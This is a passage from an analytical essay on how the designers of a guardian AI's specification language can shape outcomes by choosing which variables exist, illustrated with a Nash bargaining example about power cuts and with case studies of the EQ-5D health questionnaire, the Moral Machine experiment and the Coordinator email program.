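The groups use the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950. Dalrymple has asked for research on bargaining methods of this general kind for guardian AIs. For each plan, the groups multiply together their gains compared with no agreement, then choose the plan with the largest product. Here that is P4, with 7 × 6 × 7 = 294.

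Multiplying has some advantages over adding. A plan that gives any group no gain scores zero, however much the others like it. The units also don't matter. If A scored the plans out of 100 instead of 10, every product would be ten times larger and the order would stay the same, so nobody has to decide whether a 7 for the north is as much satisfaction as a 7 for the employers. Finally, removing a losing plan never changes the winner.

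Suppose the world model records only *n* and *s*. P3 and P4 have the same values of both, so nobody can write a requirement that selects P4. The groups choose among the other three plans, and P1 wins with a product of 180. The north gets 9 instead of 7, the south 4 instead of 6, and the employers 5 instead of 7. The bargaining was as fair as before, and no group was outvoted.

How much extra influence would A have needed to get P1 openly, with P4 on the table? In the weighted version of Nash's rule, each group's gain is raised to a power equal to its bargaining weight. If A has weight *w* and the others have weight 1, P1 beats P4 when

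9^*w* × 4 × 5 > 7^*w* × 6 × 7

(9/7)^*w* > 42/20 = 2.1

*w* > ln 2.1 / ln(9/7) ≈ 0.742/0.251 ≈ 2.95

For P1 to win, A would need about 2.95 times the weight of each other group. A whole-number weight has the same effect as sending that many identical delegations. With two northern delegations, P4 still wins by 2,058 to 1,620, but with three, P1 wins by 14,580 to 14,406. B and C would certainly notice three northern delegations, but they could easily fail to notice that a column was missing from a database.

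The ratio of 2.95 measures how much open privilege would have had the same effect, but it is a poor measure of how much A gains. If P4 were worth 8 to the north instead of 7, A would need about 6.3 times the weight to get P1, even though its gain from the omission would fall from 2 to 1. Anyone who quotes the ratio should also give the gain.

The same omission is worth different amounts to different groups. To get its favourite, P2, the south would need both P4 and P1 to be missing. The employers' favourite is P4, so no omission can help them. In principle, a designer could obtain any of the four plans, including P3, which has the lowest product, by leaving out the other three. But she would need a defensible engineering reason for each omission, and the more plans she left out, the harder it would be to find those reasons.

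### How easily the gain disappears

These numbers were chosen to make the omission matter, so it is worth changing a few of them.

Suppose the south has a small generator of its own and values having no agreement at 1 instead of 0. Its gains from the four plans are now 3, 7, 4 and 5. P4 still wins if it is available. Without it, P1 scores 9 × 3 × 5 = 135 and P2 scores 4 × 7 × 5 = 140, so P2 wins and the north gets 4. A designer who left out P4 to help the north would have left it 3 points worse off. Romer and Rosenthal's point about fallbacks applies here too, since omitting P4 helps the north only while the south has no fallback of its own.

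The groups could also take turns. Without P4, the best rotation uses P1 on three evenings out of five and P2 on the other two. On average the north gets 7, the south 5.6 and the employers 5, for a product of 196, which beats P1 alone. The north gets exactly what P4 would have given it, so nobody gains from omitting P4, though the south and the employers are still worse off. The rotation is available only if the specification language can express it, and some reward functions can't, so the choice of language can determine whether anyone gains from the omission.

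Finally, the south could exaggerate. If it claims that P2 is worth 10 to it, P2 scores 200 and wins. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, a 1987 article on legislatures, discusses the same kind of manoeuvre, strategic voting. Earlier theorists had found that an agenda-setter is close to a dictator if everyone votes sincerely, but much weaker if everyone votes strategically. The article argues that they had considered only one type of agenda, and that the agenda-setter regains influence even over strategic voters once every type permitted by ordinary parliamentary practice is included. In the power-cut case, the south can get P2 instead of P1 by exaggerating, but it cannot get P4, because no report of its preferences can refer to P4.

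### Do designers outrank stakeholders?

There are at least three good objections to concluding from the four-plan case that designers outrank the stakeholders who fill in the preferences afterwards.

The most damaging problem is that designers may not know who gains. Suppose a designer wants to help the north but doesn't know how anyone values the four plans, so she drops one at random. Three times out of four this changes nothing, because P4 still wins. Dropping P4 gains the north 2, so her average gain for the north is 0.5. If the south turns out to have a generator, the average becomes a loss of 0.75. Real designers usually know more than this, since they can easily guess that northerners would prefer southerners to have the power cuts. But an ontology contains hundreds of terms, and for most of them even a designer trying to favour one side would struggle to say who benefits.

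Designers may also have no such aim, and the grid engineer had none. Bachrach and Baratz would still say she had power, because they count barriers that people raise unconsciously. Dahl's definition of power, the ability to get somebody to do what they would not otherwise do, fits her less well. She changed what the groups agreed on, but she couldn't have directed them toward a particular outcome, because she didn't know she was influencing them.

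The two situations call for different remedies. A designer has *unintended influence* if her choice of terms changes the outcome without her knowing it. She has *agenda power* if she can use that choice to get an outcome she wants. The simplest way to tell which she has is to show her the missing option. If she readily adds a field for empty buildings, she only needed the information. If she keeps refusing after a timed verification run shows that the field adds little time, that looks much more like agenda power. Agenda power doesn't require bad motives. Romer and Rosenthal describe superintendents who sincerely think more schooling is good for the town.

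Unintended influence can also turn into power without anyone changing the model. Suppose a northern councillor notices that P4 can't be stated in the model. He can keep it out just by arguing, each time somebody proposes a new field, that the present model works well and that changes are expensive. This is much easier than designing an ontology to suit the north, and a sensible investigator would look for it first.

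The last objection is that stakeholders may overrule the designers later. This limits how long the gain lasts, but does less to discourage anyone from trying. If the groups eventually get P4 added, the north receives the 7 it would have had from the start. In the original case, with no generator in the south, the north loses nothing by a failed attempt except perhaps some goodwill. It also gains from any delay, since with 50 evenings of shortage a year and a revision that takes two years, it collects its extra 2 points 100 times.

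So it doesn't follow that designers generally outrank stakeholders, in the sense of prevailing when the two disagree. In the four-plan case, designers can stop an outcome without a vote, but they can seldom pick one, and stakeholders with a veto can send the whole model back. However, stakeholders can't recover P4 by bargaining harder inside the model.

### Four conditions for a serious advantage

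The designers' advantage is serious when four conditions hold together. The calculation above explains why each one matters.

The calculation holds only if there is one vocabulary. If a university team keeps a second model of the same grid that records empty buildings, any of the three groups can use it to propose P4, provided the groups have some way to bargain over different models. Romer and Rosenthal compare the proposer to a monopolist protected by "barriers to entry". Here, the barriers are the cost of building a second model and the guardian AI's refusal to accept proofs about any model but its own.

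Control of the vocabulary is valuable only if stakeholders have no acceptable alternative to the model. A generator worth a single point was enough to reverse the north's gain. A tester can ask each group what happens to it if it rejects the model, and whether it could tolerate that for a month or only for an evening. Households on ventilators will typically have the worst fallback, so they are in the weakest position to hold out for a better vocabulary.

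For control of the vocabulary to be worth much, the vocabulary also has to be hard to revise. The relevant estimate is how many decisions the guardian AI will make before a new term can take effect. A two-month wait means eight or nine decisions for a planner that acts on 50 evenings a year, but more than 100 million for a guardian AI that checks thousands of software actions a minute.

The effects also have to be hard to see. If the south knew about P4, it could threaten to sign nothing else, and that might well work. But it knows only that the cuts always fall on the south, which it may blame on bad luck or poor negotiators. The paired-situations test is the easiest remedy, because it doesn't require permission to change the model.

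Removing one condition may be enough. In the example, a rival model, a tolerable fallback or a quick revision would each remove most of the north's gain. Publicity alone is weaker, since people can see an omission and still be unable to act on it. A stakeholder with limited time should therefore probably ask first for the right to reject the model and keep a tolerable fallback, and only then for a seat on the committee that sets thresholds.

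These four conditions concern who gains from a vocabulary. A designer could meet none of them and still be doing something objectionable if she had no right to impose her terms on the public.

### When may anyone impose a vocabulary?

Philosophers who practise *conceptual engineering* try to improve concepts as well as describe them, and many regret how hard it is to get people to adopt the improved versions. Queloz and Bieber (2022) argue in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* that a liberal democracy has good reasons to keep adoption difficult.

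One reason comes from the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought institutions should be designed mainly to prevent the worst abuses. On Queloz and Bieber's reading, this means giving them no more power than we would risk seeing in the wrong hands. A body able to improve everyone's concepts could also make them worse, and already powerful people would be well placed to capture it. The other reason is that democracy requires consent. If rulers can decide what counts as a legitimate use of power, they can bring about the consent that was supposed to restrain them. Queloz and Bieber call these *pro tanto* reasons, meaning other considerations can outweigh them.

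A guardian AI only partly fits Queloz and Bieber's account. It doesn't interfere with how people think or speak, so a nurse can still say "ventilator". But it goes further than anything they discuss, because their conceptual engineers need people to take up a new concept, while a guardian AI enforces its designers' concepts whether or not anyone else has adopted them. Shklar's worry about unchecked power therefore applies in full.

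The argument about consent applies when the operator uses the guardian AI's results to justify keeping it. If the model's default level of welfare makes a two-hour cut harmless by definition, the operator could truthfully announce after a year of such cuts that the system had caused no harm. If residents then voted to renew the system because of that announcement, their apparent approval would be partly a result of the definition.

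Queloz and Bieber make an exception for professions that depend on everyone using the same terms. The World Health Organization publishes and regularly revises an international classification of diseases so that doctors, lawyers and insurers can mean the same thing by a diagnosis. Law has similar arrangements, and electricity grids need them because neighbouring operators have to agree on what a megawatt and an outage are. That is a good reason to make engineers record *n* and *s*, but not to limit residents to demands about *n* and *s*, since operators could coordinate just as well if the model also recorded empty buildings.

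Designers may answer that a verifier needs precise terms, and that "empty building" is less precise than "megawatt". *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* (Queloz, 2022) argues that greater precision or consistency doesn't generally give people a reason to accept an engineered concept unless they were already aiming for those qualities. The grid engineer is aiming for them, so she has a reason to accept the precise term, but the resident would need to hear what the term does for her.

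Queloz and Bieber discuss a cost of making concepts hard to change, which is that the obstacles protect existing concepts even if they are oppressive. They reply that a new power over concepts would probably fall to the people who benefit from the old ones. This reply is convincing for a whole society, where many concepts compete and nobody is in charge, but it is weaker for a guardian AI, where somebody has already installed a single vocabulary and obstacles to changing it protect whoever chose it. Queloz and Bieber want new concepts to be hard to impose because they fear concentrated power. For a guardian AI, the same fear is a reason to make installed concepts easy to challenge.

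In domains where some control over concepts is justified, they recommend three checks: keep the control within a narrow domain, declare openly that someone has engineered the concepts, and hold the engineers accountable. For the power-cut planner, a narrow domain would mean that nobody reuses its definition of harm to run an ambulance service without a fresh decision. Openness would mean telling residents that a two-hour cut doesn't count as harm, in the same announcement that reports no harm.

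Accountability is the hardest to arrange. Queloz and Bieber suggest organising the responsible body democratically, so that its members can be voted out. Residents can't vote out a company's modelling team, but if the council were given the right to refuse the team's model, they could vote out a councillor who didn't use that right.

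## What happened where experts set the categories and the public filled them in

The omission mattered in the four-plan example because of the numbers, which were invented. A health questionnaire, an online experiment about self-driving cars and an office program from the 1980s offer evidence from real preferences. In all three, specialists fixed the categories and other people supplied answers within them.

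### A health questionnaire with five dimensions

Health services that can't pay for everything often compare treatments by their cost per *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in worse health counts as less, such as 0.8. To value a health state, researchers often use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, in which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels for each dimension, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states.

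Members of the public then supply the values. *POPUP*, a study of typical scores in eight countries, explains that each country's set of values represents the preferences of its general population. Full health scores 1, being dead scores 0, and health states that people consider worse than death score below 0.

The researchers who chose the five dimensions are designers in this report's sense, and the people surveyed are stakeholders. The public can't give hearing a weight, however much it minds deafness, because hearing isn't one of the dimensions. The questionnaire can still pick up some effects of deafness, since someone who can't follow a conversation may report anxiety or trouble with usual activities. Whether these indirect answers are good enough is an empirical question.

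Researchers can investigate it because a rival questionnaire exists, the Health Utilities Index Mark 3 (HUI3). The HUI3 has eight dimensions: vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, cognition and pain. *Comparison of the benefits of cochlear implantation versus contra-lateral routing of signal*, the plan for a trial of hearing devices, reports that the HUI3's values come from a sample of the Canadian public.

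### What a question about hearing is worth

*Cost-effectiveness analysis of cochlear dose reduction by proton beam therapy for medulloblastoma* is about children with a brain tumour whose treatment can destroy their hearing. To value the damage, the analysts used scores that Barton and his colleagues had collected from people with hearing aids. These people completed three questionnaires, averaging 0.807 on the EQ-5D, 0.792 on the SF-6D and 0.644 on the HUI3.

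If a child would otherwise have been in full health, avoiding the hearing loss would be worth 1 − 0.807 = 0.193 QALYs a year on the EQ-5D and 1 − 0.644 = 0.356 on the HUI3. The same treatment at the same price would therefore cost nearly twice as much per QALY on the EQ-5D. This calculation overstates both losses, because people with hearing aids have other health problems too. The analysts reported results for all three questionnaires separately because they thought the HUI3 might be more sensitive to hearing loss.

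Hearing aids and implants are judged by how much they raise the score. *A cost-utility analysis of the transcutaneous Osia System* compares two hearing implants in Spain, using the HUI3 because it covers hearing and speech. One implant raises the score by 0.09 and the other by 0.048. *Comparative Clinical Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Cochlear Osia System* treats a rise of 0.03 on the HUI3 as clinically meaningful, and both implants exceed this. The better implant costs €3,587 more over a lifetime and adds 0.7711 QALYs, or €4,651 per QALY. If a questionnaire with no hearing dimension picked up only a quarter of that benefit, the figure would be about €18,600 per QALY. If it picked up none, the better implant would not appear to be worth any extra cost.

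Published estimates for hearing aids vary far more than that. *Cost-utility analysis of hearing aid device for older adults in the community*, a study from Singapore, cites a range of $9,702 to $721,942 per QALY, about a 74-fold difference. The researchers say the way people measured health values can explain this variation. That is probably too strong, because the studies also used different designs, from before-and-after comparisons to simulated patients. But cost per QALY is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs, so when a questionnaire registers almost no gain, a small change in that gain greatly changes the result.

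The evidence for the HUI3 is thinner than many specialists' confidence in it suggests. *Factors contributing to clinically important health utility gains in cochlear implant recipients* describes it as the only one of the three questionnaires that is sensitive to changes in hearing, and notes that funding bodies use the resulting cost-effectiveness analyses. But *An assessment of validity and responsiveness of generic measures*, a review, found eight studies with enough information to judge whether the EQ-5D or the HUI3 responds to treatment for hearing loss, and only two had set out to test this. In one study, HUI3 scores correlated poorly with two tests of how well people understood speech, though a hearing-specific questionnaire did no better.

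*Economic evaluation of hearing aid use and quality of life*, a survey of older adults in India, appears to be a counterexample. Hearing-aid users averaged 0.832 on the EQ-5D and non-users 0.601, a difference of 0.231, which is much larger than the gains in the Spanish study. But the survey compared different people, not the same people before and after getting a hearing aid, and those who can get one may be better off in other ways. Users with severe hearing loss also scored higher than users with mild loss, 0.904 against 0.763, which is hard to explain by differences in hearing.

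A larger score isn't necessarily more accurate, because a question about hearing may remind people of a problem they rarely think about. The comparison shows that the choice of dimensions matters, but it can't show how much weight hearing should have.

### Ten years of repairs

One obvious repair is to add a question, which researchers call a *bolt-on*. Yang, Rowen and colleagues (2015), in *An Exploratory Study to Test the Impact on Three “Bolt-On” Items*, wrote bolt-ons for vision, hearing and tiredness, each with three levels. They attached every level to three ordinary EQ-5D states, making nine states per condition, and asked 300 members of the British public to value states with and without the additions. Using several states matters because people may mind deafness more, or less, when they are also in pain. If so, an analyst can't just subtract a fixed amount for deafness from the existing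 score.

*A qualitative systematic review of the impact of hearing*, written as groundwork for a hearing bolt-on, reports that members of the public, like the research teams, thought the EQ-5D left out important aspects of health, including loss of the senses. It recommends involving people who have lived with a condition when writing questions about it.

Progress since then has been slow. *Comparative performance of EQ-5D-5L bolt-ons in China and the Netherlands* tested eight bolt-ons, seven of which are candidates for an official "Toolbox" that is still experimental. Six of those seven were worded differently in the test than in the Toolbox, so even after people agree to ask about hearing, someone still has to choose the words. In Hong Kong, *Exploring potential EQ-5D bolt-on dimensions with a qualitative approach* found that people welcomed additions, but that the most suitable ones may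 differ between communities. It also notes that EuroQol, the group behind the EQ-5D, never intended to cover every dimension of health.

Each new five-level question multiplies the number of states by five, so adding all eight would raise it from 3,125 to about 1.2 billion. Researchers can ask about a sample of states and estimate the rest, but the people they ask still have to imagine a whole state at once, which gets harder as the number of dimensions grows.

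The other argument for a short, fixed list is comparability. If a hearing-aid study includes a hearing question and a knee-surgery study doesn't, a funding body can't tell whether a QALY from one equals a QALY from the other. Manufacturers would also have a reason to choose whichever extra questions made their products look best.

EuroQol's more ambitious fix is a new questionnaire, the EQ Health and Wellbeing, meant to cover health, social care and the effects on people who care for a relative unpaid. Economic evaluations often ignore these carers, according to *The psychometric performance of the EQ-HWB-9 for measuring health and wellbeing*. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* says the developers didn't think the public could feasibly value all 25 questions with the usual methods, so they made a short version with nine. With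 five possible answers to each question, the short version still describes 1,953,125 states. Researchers calculate the values of these states from 36 estimated numbers, one for each step down on each question.

The nine questions cover mobility, daily activities, exhaustion, loneliness, cognition, anxiety, sadness, control and pain. A carer can now report exhaustion and loneliness directly. Hearing is still missing from the version that analysts use to calculate QALYs, so hearing loss counts only if it affects a person's other answers.

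Researchers tested in 2025 whether the new questionnaire works. Mukuria (2025), in *OP79 Innovations In Measuring And Valuing Outcomes*, compared three ways of getting values from the British public, with samples of 600, 300 and 300. In every study, more than 70 per cent of answers about understanding were favourable, though interviews found some misunderstandings. Keetharuth, Mukuria and colleagues (2025), in *EQ Health and Wellbeing EQ-HWB*, gave the questionnaires to 767 patients and 302 members of the public to check whether the answers were stable and agreed with established measures. *Are the EQ-5D-5L and EQ-HWB-9 valid instruments for measuring informal carer outcomes* covers carers in several countries but still had to score the short version with a British pilot set of values.

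Experts again chose most of the terms. *Developing a quality of life framework from the perspective of laypeople* describes how researchers found the topics by reviewing literature, drew the questions from existing questionnaires, and used statistical tests to select among them. The study instead asked laypeople in China what a good life involves and compared their answers with the experts' list.

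Modellers working on a single problem can move much faster. In *Early Health Economic Modeling of Novel Therapeutics in Age-Related Hearing Loss*, the team replaced the EQ-5D with the HUI3 because the EQ-5D has poor sensitivity to hearing loss. When the experts they consulted said the model left out difficulty with everyday tasks, the team added it, which lowered the value of mild hearing loss from 0.80 to 0.74. They did not make this adjustment for people with cochlear implants because they had no data.

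The rival questionnaire is the most useful part of this case for a safety specification. Because it measured health in different terms, people could use numbers to argue about how the EQ-5D treats hearing. The case also gives designers a legitimate reason to refuse a new term, since every addition makes the public's job harder and weakens comparisons with earlier decisions.

The comparison with a guardian AI fails in two ways. A hearing problem can still affect an EQ-5D score through other dimensions, whereas nothing about a ventilator affects *n* or *s*. Also, a funding committee reads the score before it decides, so it can consider a HUI3 analysis from a hearing specialist, but a guardian AI that accepts only proofs about its own model can't.

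### Whom should a car spare?

The second case concerns how to ask people for their preferences. For *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues ran a website that showed visitors accidents a self-driving car couldn't avoid. The car could either stay on course or swerve, killing different characters in each case, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

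The characters and situations varied in nine ways, including age, sex, fitness, social status, the number of lives and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers used the decisions to estimate how much each feature affected a character's chance of being spared. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. People also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Their preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people were weaker but clear.

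Awad and colleagues pointed out that the result on age conflicted with a German ethics commission's 2017 rule against distinguishing between people by personal features. They didn't think policymakers had to follow public opinion, but warned of a backlash the first time a car sacrificed children.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the website gave people no good way to say they wanted equal treatment. They surveyed 2,352 people in Britain and the United States, using samples that roughly matched each population. They randomly assigned about half of the respondents to choose between two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

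Of the people given two options, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, but when equal treatment was offered as a third option, 97.9 per cent chose that. The two-option answers weren't random. If everyone who wanted equality had tossed a coin, and everyone else had chosen women, only about 51 per cent would have saved women. People who want a car to ignore sex apparently still have a preference when forced to choose, and the two-option question can't distinguish them from people who want manufacturers to program that preference into cars.

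Bigman and Gray ran two other surveys. In one, with 843 Americans, they reworded the third option to mention killing. Large majorities still preferred equal treatment for sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7), but 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In the other, 993 Americans chose between a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, and one that also considered age, sex and status. The first car got 89.9 per cent of the choices.

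### The reply, and what survived it

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the original team of Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defended their method but conceded that individual visitors could not state a preference for equality. A visitor who thought age shouldn't count could have ignored it and decided by the other features. If millions had done so, age would have ranked last.

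They also objected to the new survey's wording. The first two options in Bigman and Gray's main survey said "kill", while the third said only "treat equally". An equally accurate description of the third would have been killing children and old people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray made the third option's wording less attractive, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

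The team already had unpublished data on equal treatment from 585,531 people. After making 13 decisions, visitors to the website could adjust nine sliders to show how much each feature should matter, and the middle position meant equal treatment.

On the sliders, equal treatment was the most common answer for sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course, all of which had shown weak preferences in the main experiment. The four strong preferences remained, including the one for sparing the young. The only clear reversal was on social status, where people's clicks had favoured executives but most people preferred equal treatment on the slider.

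The sliders aren't neutral either, because each one started at the software's estimate of that visitor's preference. Only about a third of visitors moved the least-adjusted one, so the sliders would tend to agree with the clicks. Visitors to the website had also chosen to take part, whereas Bigman and Gray had tried to match the general population.

Given the evidence from both sides, a manufacturer should not program cars to prefer executives based on the original data. The same seems true of preferences about sex and fitness. Age remains in dispute, since about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and the elderly treated equally, while the sliders showed a strong preference for children. The preference for saving more lives appeared with every method.

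The website made it hard for people to express a preference for equal treatment. Each question concerned a single crash in which somebody had to die. "Ignore people's sex" is a rule about how the car should behave across many crashes, so no single click can express it. Safety specifications can include the same kind of rule. For example, checking the rule that postcode should make no difference to a power cut requires comparing two runs. If designers learn a specification by asking residents which of two plans they prefer, the residents may never get a chance to state such a rule. They should be able to answer "neither" and to say which facts a planner mustn't use.

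Bigman and Gray suggest that cars could treat people equally by not detecting their sex, age or class. A car that detects only the number of people in its path, for example, can't favour executives. Leaving out a category can therefore protect people, provided no other variable reveals the same information.

This case differs from a guardian AI because no car acted on the results. Awad and colleagues thought policymakers were extremely unlikely ever to propose discriminating by social status. Other researchers could therefore challenge the categories before anyone used them to decide who lived.

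### Labels for office messages

The Coordinator was an email program in which people labeled each message with the kind of act it performed. Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, and Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, based it on *speech act theory*. This branch of philosophy holds that people use language to do things as well as to describe them. Someone who says "I'll send it by Friday", for example, is making a promise.

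To send a message, a user picked a label such as "request" from a short list, wrote the text and entered any dates. The recipient could accept, refuse or make a counter-offer. Each reply led to a new set of possible moves until the two people completed or abandoned the task. De Michelis (1990), in *Computer Support for Cooperative Work*, describes an insurance business that installed the program at 25 British offices and one in Germany. A branch manager who needed a commission cheque could ask head office for a reply by the next day. If head office was late and gave no reason, the program logged the delay.

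Winograd (1987) wrote in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* that designers work within a perspective that shapes which questions they ask and what solutions they look for.

Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, argued that this perspective carried an agenda of discipline and control over employees. She drew partly on studies of real conversation, which find that what a speaker means often becomes clear only through the listener's response. A remark like "the Milan figures look odd" might turn out to be a request, a warning or small talk. The Coordinator made the sender decide in advance which it was, and kept a record that colleagues could later use to hold the sender to account.

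The other part was about power. Suchman borrowed an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had studied American teenagers with fast cars. Adults called them "teenagers" and claimed to know what teenagers were like, but the drivers called themselves "hotrodders" and decided among themselves who counted as one and how one should behave. Suchman argued that people lose something when outsiders impose categories on them, even accurate ones. She also noticed that the program's designers recommended it for organisations where authority was already stable, which to her made it a tool for preserving the existing order.

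### Winograd's grandfather

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with a story about his grandfather, who ran a small business out of his pocket, putting in customers' money and paying suppliers from it. This worked with one or two employees, but as the business grew he needed proper accounts, partly because the tax authorities required records. If every firm invented its own bookkeeping, nobody could match one firm's records against another's. Winograd argued that shared labels for requests and promises likewise let people coordinate when they are too far apart to sort out misunderstandings in person.

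He rejected the idea that the labels had to describe everything about a conversation, since a notation for dance doesn't stop anyone from studying dance in other ways. But he conceded to Suchman that explicit labels suit some workplaces better than others, that designers can produce good labels only with the people whose work the labels represent, and that it is dangerous to believe any set of labels captures everything that matters to people.

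Winograd's defence is persuasive about having shared categories, but less so about who should choose them. Accounting rules come with auditors, courts and public bodies that can change them. A software company chose the Coordinator's labels, and managers bought the program. The software let a clerk refuse her manager's request, but the label wouldn't show how risky refusing was for her.

In *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995), Suchman accepted that categories can help people as well as constrain them, and that general categories can be useful. She objected to some people deciding which categories were good for others. Even if the labels made an office more efficient, she would still want to ask whose interests the efficiency served. Her objection is close to the complaint about agenda power, except that the people affected could see the categories every time they sent a message.

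### How users responded

Suchman acknowledged that she had analysed the designers' writings, not the program in use. The evidence from users is patchy. De Michelis reports a trial at Pacific Bell, an American telephone company, with 15 employees in different places and jobs. They had no major difficulties with the program, but reacted badly to its structured use of language. De Michelis attributes this reaction mainly to a need for training. Everyone had taken a four-hour course, and a support person then spent at least two more hours with each employee.

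The employees may equally well have understood the labels and disliked them. The trial can't settle this. According to *A case study of CSCW in a dispersed organization* (1988), the researchers wanted to evaluate both the program as a communication tool and the theory behind it, but managed to evaluate only the program.

Other reports are similarly mixed. Suchman cites field studies in which people used the features they liked and ignored the rest, and she suggests that where the program succeeded, it was because people could adapt it to local needs. Dix, Finlay and colleagues (1993) say in their lecture slides for *Human-Computer Interaction* that users had to fit their messages into the program's structure and didn't like it. Winograd says later versions worked well for managing engineering changes in a large factory division but badly for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory.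 He thinks people resent explicit structure when their work previously had little, and welcome it when it replaces a jumble of paper forms. That is plausible, though he helped create the approach and gives no figures.

By 1993 the company behind the program was selling a graphical tool that let employees help describe their own work. So the designers did respond, but it is hard to say how much Suchman influenced them, because the tool already existed when Winograd wrote his reply, within weeks of her conference paper.

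Users who ignored features showed the company where its categories didn't fit, without having to complain. The designers of a guardian AI would get much less of this evidence, because the people the AI affects can't send an unlabelled message or leave a field blank. Its operators would need another way to collect it, such as a button that lets a control-room official report that none of the available terms describes the problem.

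The analogy is weaker on consent and knowledge. The Coordinator's users chose the labels for their own messages and saw the results, whereas the model in the power-cut example describes people who may not know it exists.

### Size, discovery and correction

| Case | How much the categories mattered | How people found out | Who could correct them | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-5D and hearing | Possibly a twofold difference in cost per QALY when valuing avoided deafness; published costs for hearing aids differ 74-fold, for several reasons | Researchers compared it with a questionnaire that included hearing | Analysts could switch questionnaires; a new standard needs EuroQol and new public surveys | A hearing bolt-on was ready for testing by 2015; the Toolbox is still experimental |
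| Moral Machine | 87.7 per cent chose women without an equality option; 97.9 per cent chose equality with one | Other researchers ran a survey with a third option | Anyone able to run a survey | New surveys between April and July 2019, published in March 2020 |
| The Coordinator | Nobody measured it | Employees objected or ignored features, and Suchman criticised the theory | Users could work around the labels; the company could redesign them | Mixed results by 1988; a tool for employees to describe their own work by 1993 |

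Bigman and Gray's correction was the fastest, and nothing else depended on it. They could add an option to a survey without asking anyone's permission, but anyone who changes the EQ-5D has to collect new values from the public and explain how the new scores relate to thousands of old ones. This suggests that a guardian AI's vocabulary will be much easier to change before other specifications, proofs and databases refer to it.

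The effects also varied widely within each case. In the Moral Machine, the preference for executives disappeared when people could choose equality, but the preference for saving more lives didn't. That experts chose the categories is therefore not reason enough to distrust every result. A tester can change the categories and see which conclusions hold, as Halpern and Hitchcock recommend for causal models. In both the health and driving cases, a few hundred or a few thousand respondents were enough to test a new category.

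These three cases don't show how often experts choose bad categories. Researchers wrote about the cases because somebody objected, and there would have been no dispute to study if the vocabulary had worked well or if nobody had noticed what it left out.

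## Letting stakeholders propose concepts before the formal work begins

People could object to the categories in the health questionnaire, the driving experiment and the office program only after specialists had fixed them. ARIA planned its work in a similar order, with the theory of specification languages first and research on what the public wants last. Designers could reverse this order. Before choosing any variables for the power-cut planner, they could ask people in both districts what a power cut does to them and build the vocabulary from their answers.

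An engineer may object that the answers will be too vague to use, and that turning vague words into precise ones is her job.

### What precision can't settle

"Medical equipment" covers a ventilator but not a television, and it's unclear whether it covers a stairlift. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) describes three common ways of dealing with such vague terms. Some researchers assume that a true boundary exists and that a machine can find it by watching what people choose. Others think no single scheme could capture everything people value, so they defend the right to refuse a scheme. A third group thinks the boundary is wherever a community agrees to put it, and looks for definitions that treat different groups fairly.

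Dobbe and colleagues consider each of these a partial answer. Watching people's choices doesn't work when their behaviour is hard to observe, or when observing it would amount to surveillance. Refusal leaves open what to build instead. Programmers and everyone else can mean different things by "fair".

They also distinguish *uncertainty*, where a standard exists but the system hasn't learned it yet, from *indeterminacy*, where people haven't set a standard. More data helps only with uncertainty. A year of meter readings might show which homes run a ventilator, but it can't show whether a stairlift ought to count.

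Some choices stay hard even when everybody has the facts. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of *parity* from the philosopher Ruth Chang: two options are on a par if neither is better but they aren't equal. Suppose a panel can't choose between cutting off 200 households for three hours and 600 households for one hour. If the two options were equal, shortening the three-hour cut by five minutes would make it better. If the panel still can't choose, the options weren't equal. A reward function can't record parity, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Whoever fills in the numbers therefore settles the comparison for the panel, perhaps without knowing that the panel couldn't.

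The engineer could reply that people can remove vagueness by decree, and she would be right. If a statute defines medical equipment as anything on an official register, the stairlift either counts or it doesn't. But someone still needs a reason for drawing the line there, and writing the definition as a formula doesn't provide one. The defensible version of the argument is that people have to make the decision before formal work can show what follows from it.

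Dobbe and colleagues therefore want channels for *dissent*, which they define as deliberate feedback that lies outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges the basis of an agreement. People can't express dissent through a form with five boxes to tick, because its author has already anticipated the answers. They need to be able to raise concerns in their own terms while developers are still choosing features, and again when the system is in use. Developers need to test the proposals and report back. If people still disagree at the end, not building the system has to remain an option.

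Dobbe and colleagues also ask whether people can leave the system and whether they can be heard within it. A household can't easily leave the electricity grid, so being heard matters more there. They offer their framework as a preliminary, without a trial, and say little about how to decide when to end deliberation. A flood project in Yorkshire better shows what early involvement can change.

### A flood model that residents helped to build

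Pickering, a market town in North Yorkshire, flooded several times around the turn of the century and again in June 2007. The Environment Agency had considered building flood walls through the town, but the scheme cost too much to qualify for national funding. *Making Space for People* (2021), a report on the project that followed, treats the flooding as a local controversy with its own history.

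*Doing flood risk science differently* (Lane, Odoni and colleagues, 2011) contrasts the normal use of science in English and Welsh flood management with an experiment in which scientists and the public produced the knowledge together. Physical and social scientists formed the Ryedale Flood Research Group with local people, including some whose homes had flooded. Residents brought photographs and memories of past floods, and the group examined maps and computer models together. *Flood Apprentices* (Sarah Whatmore and Catharina Landström, 2011) describes these meetings.

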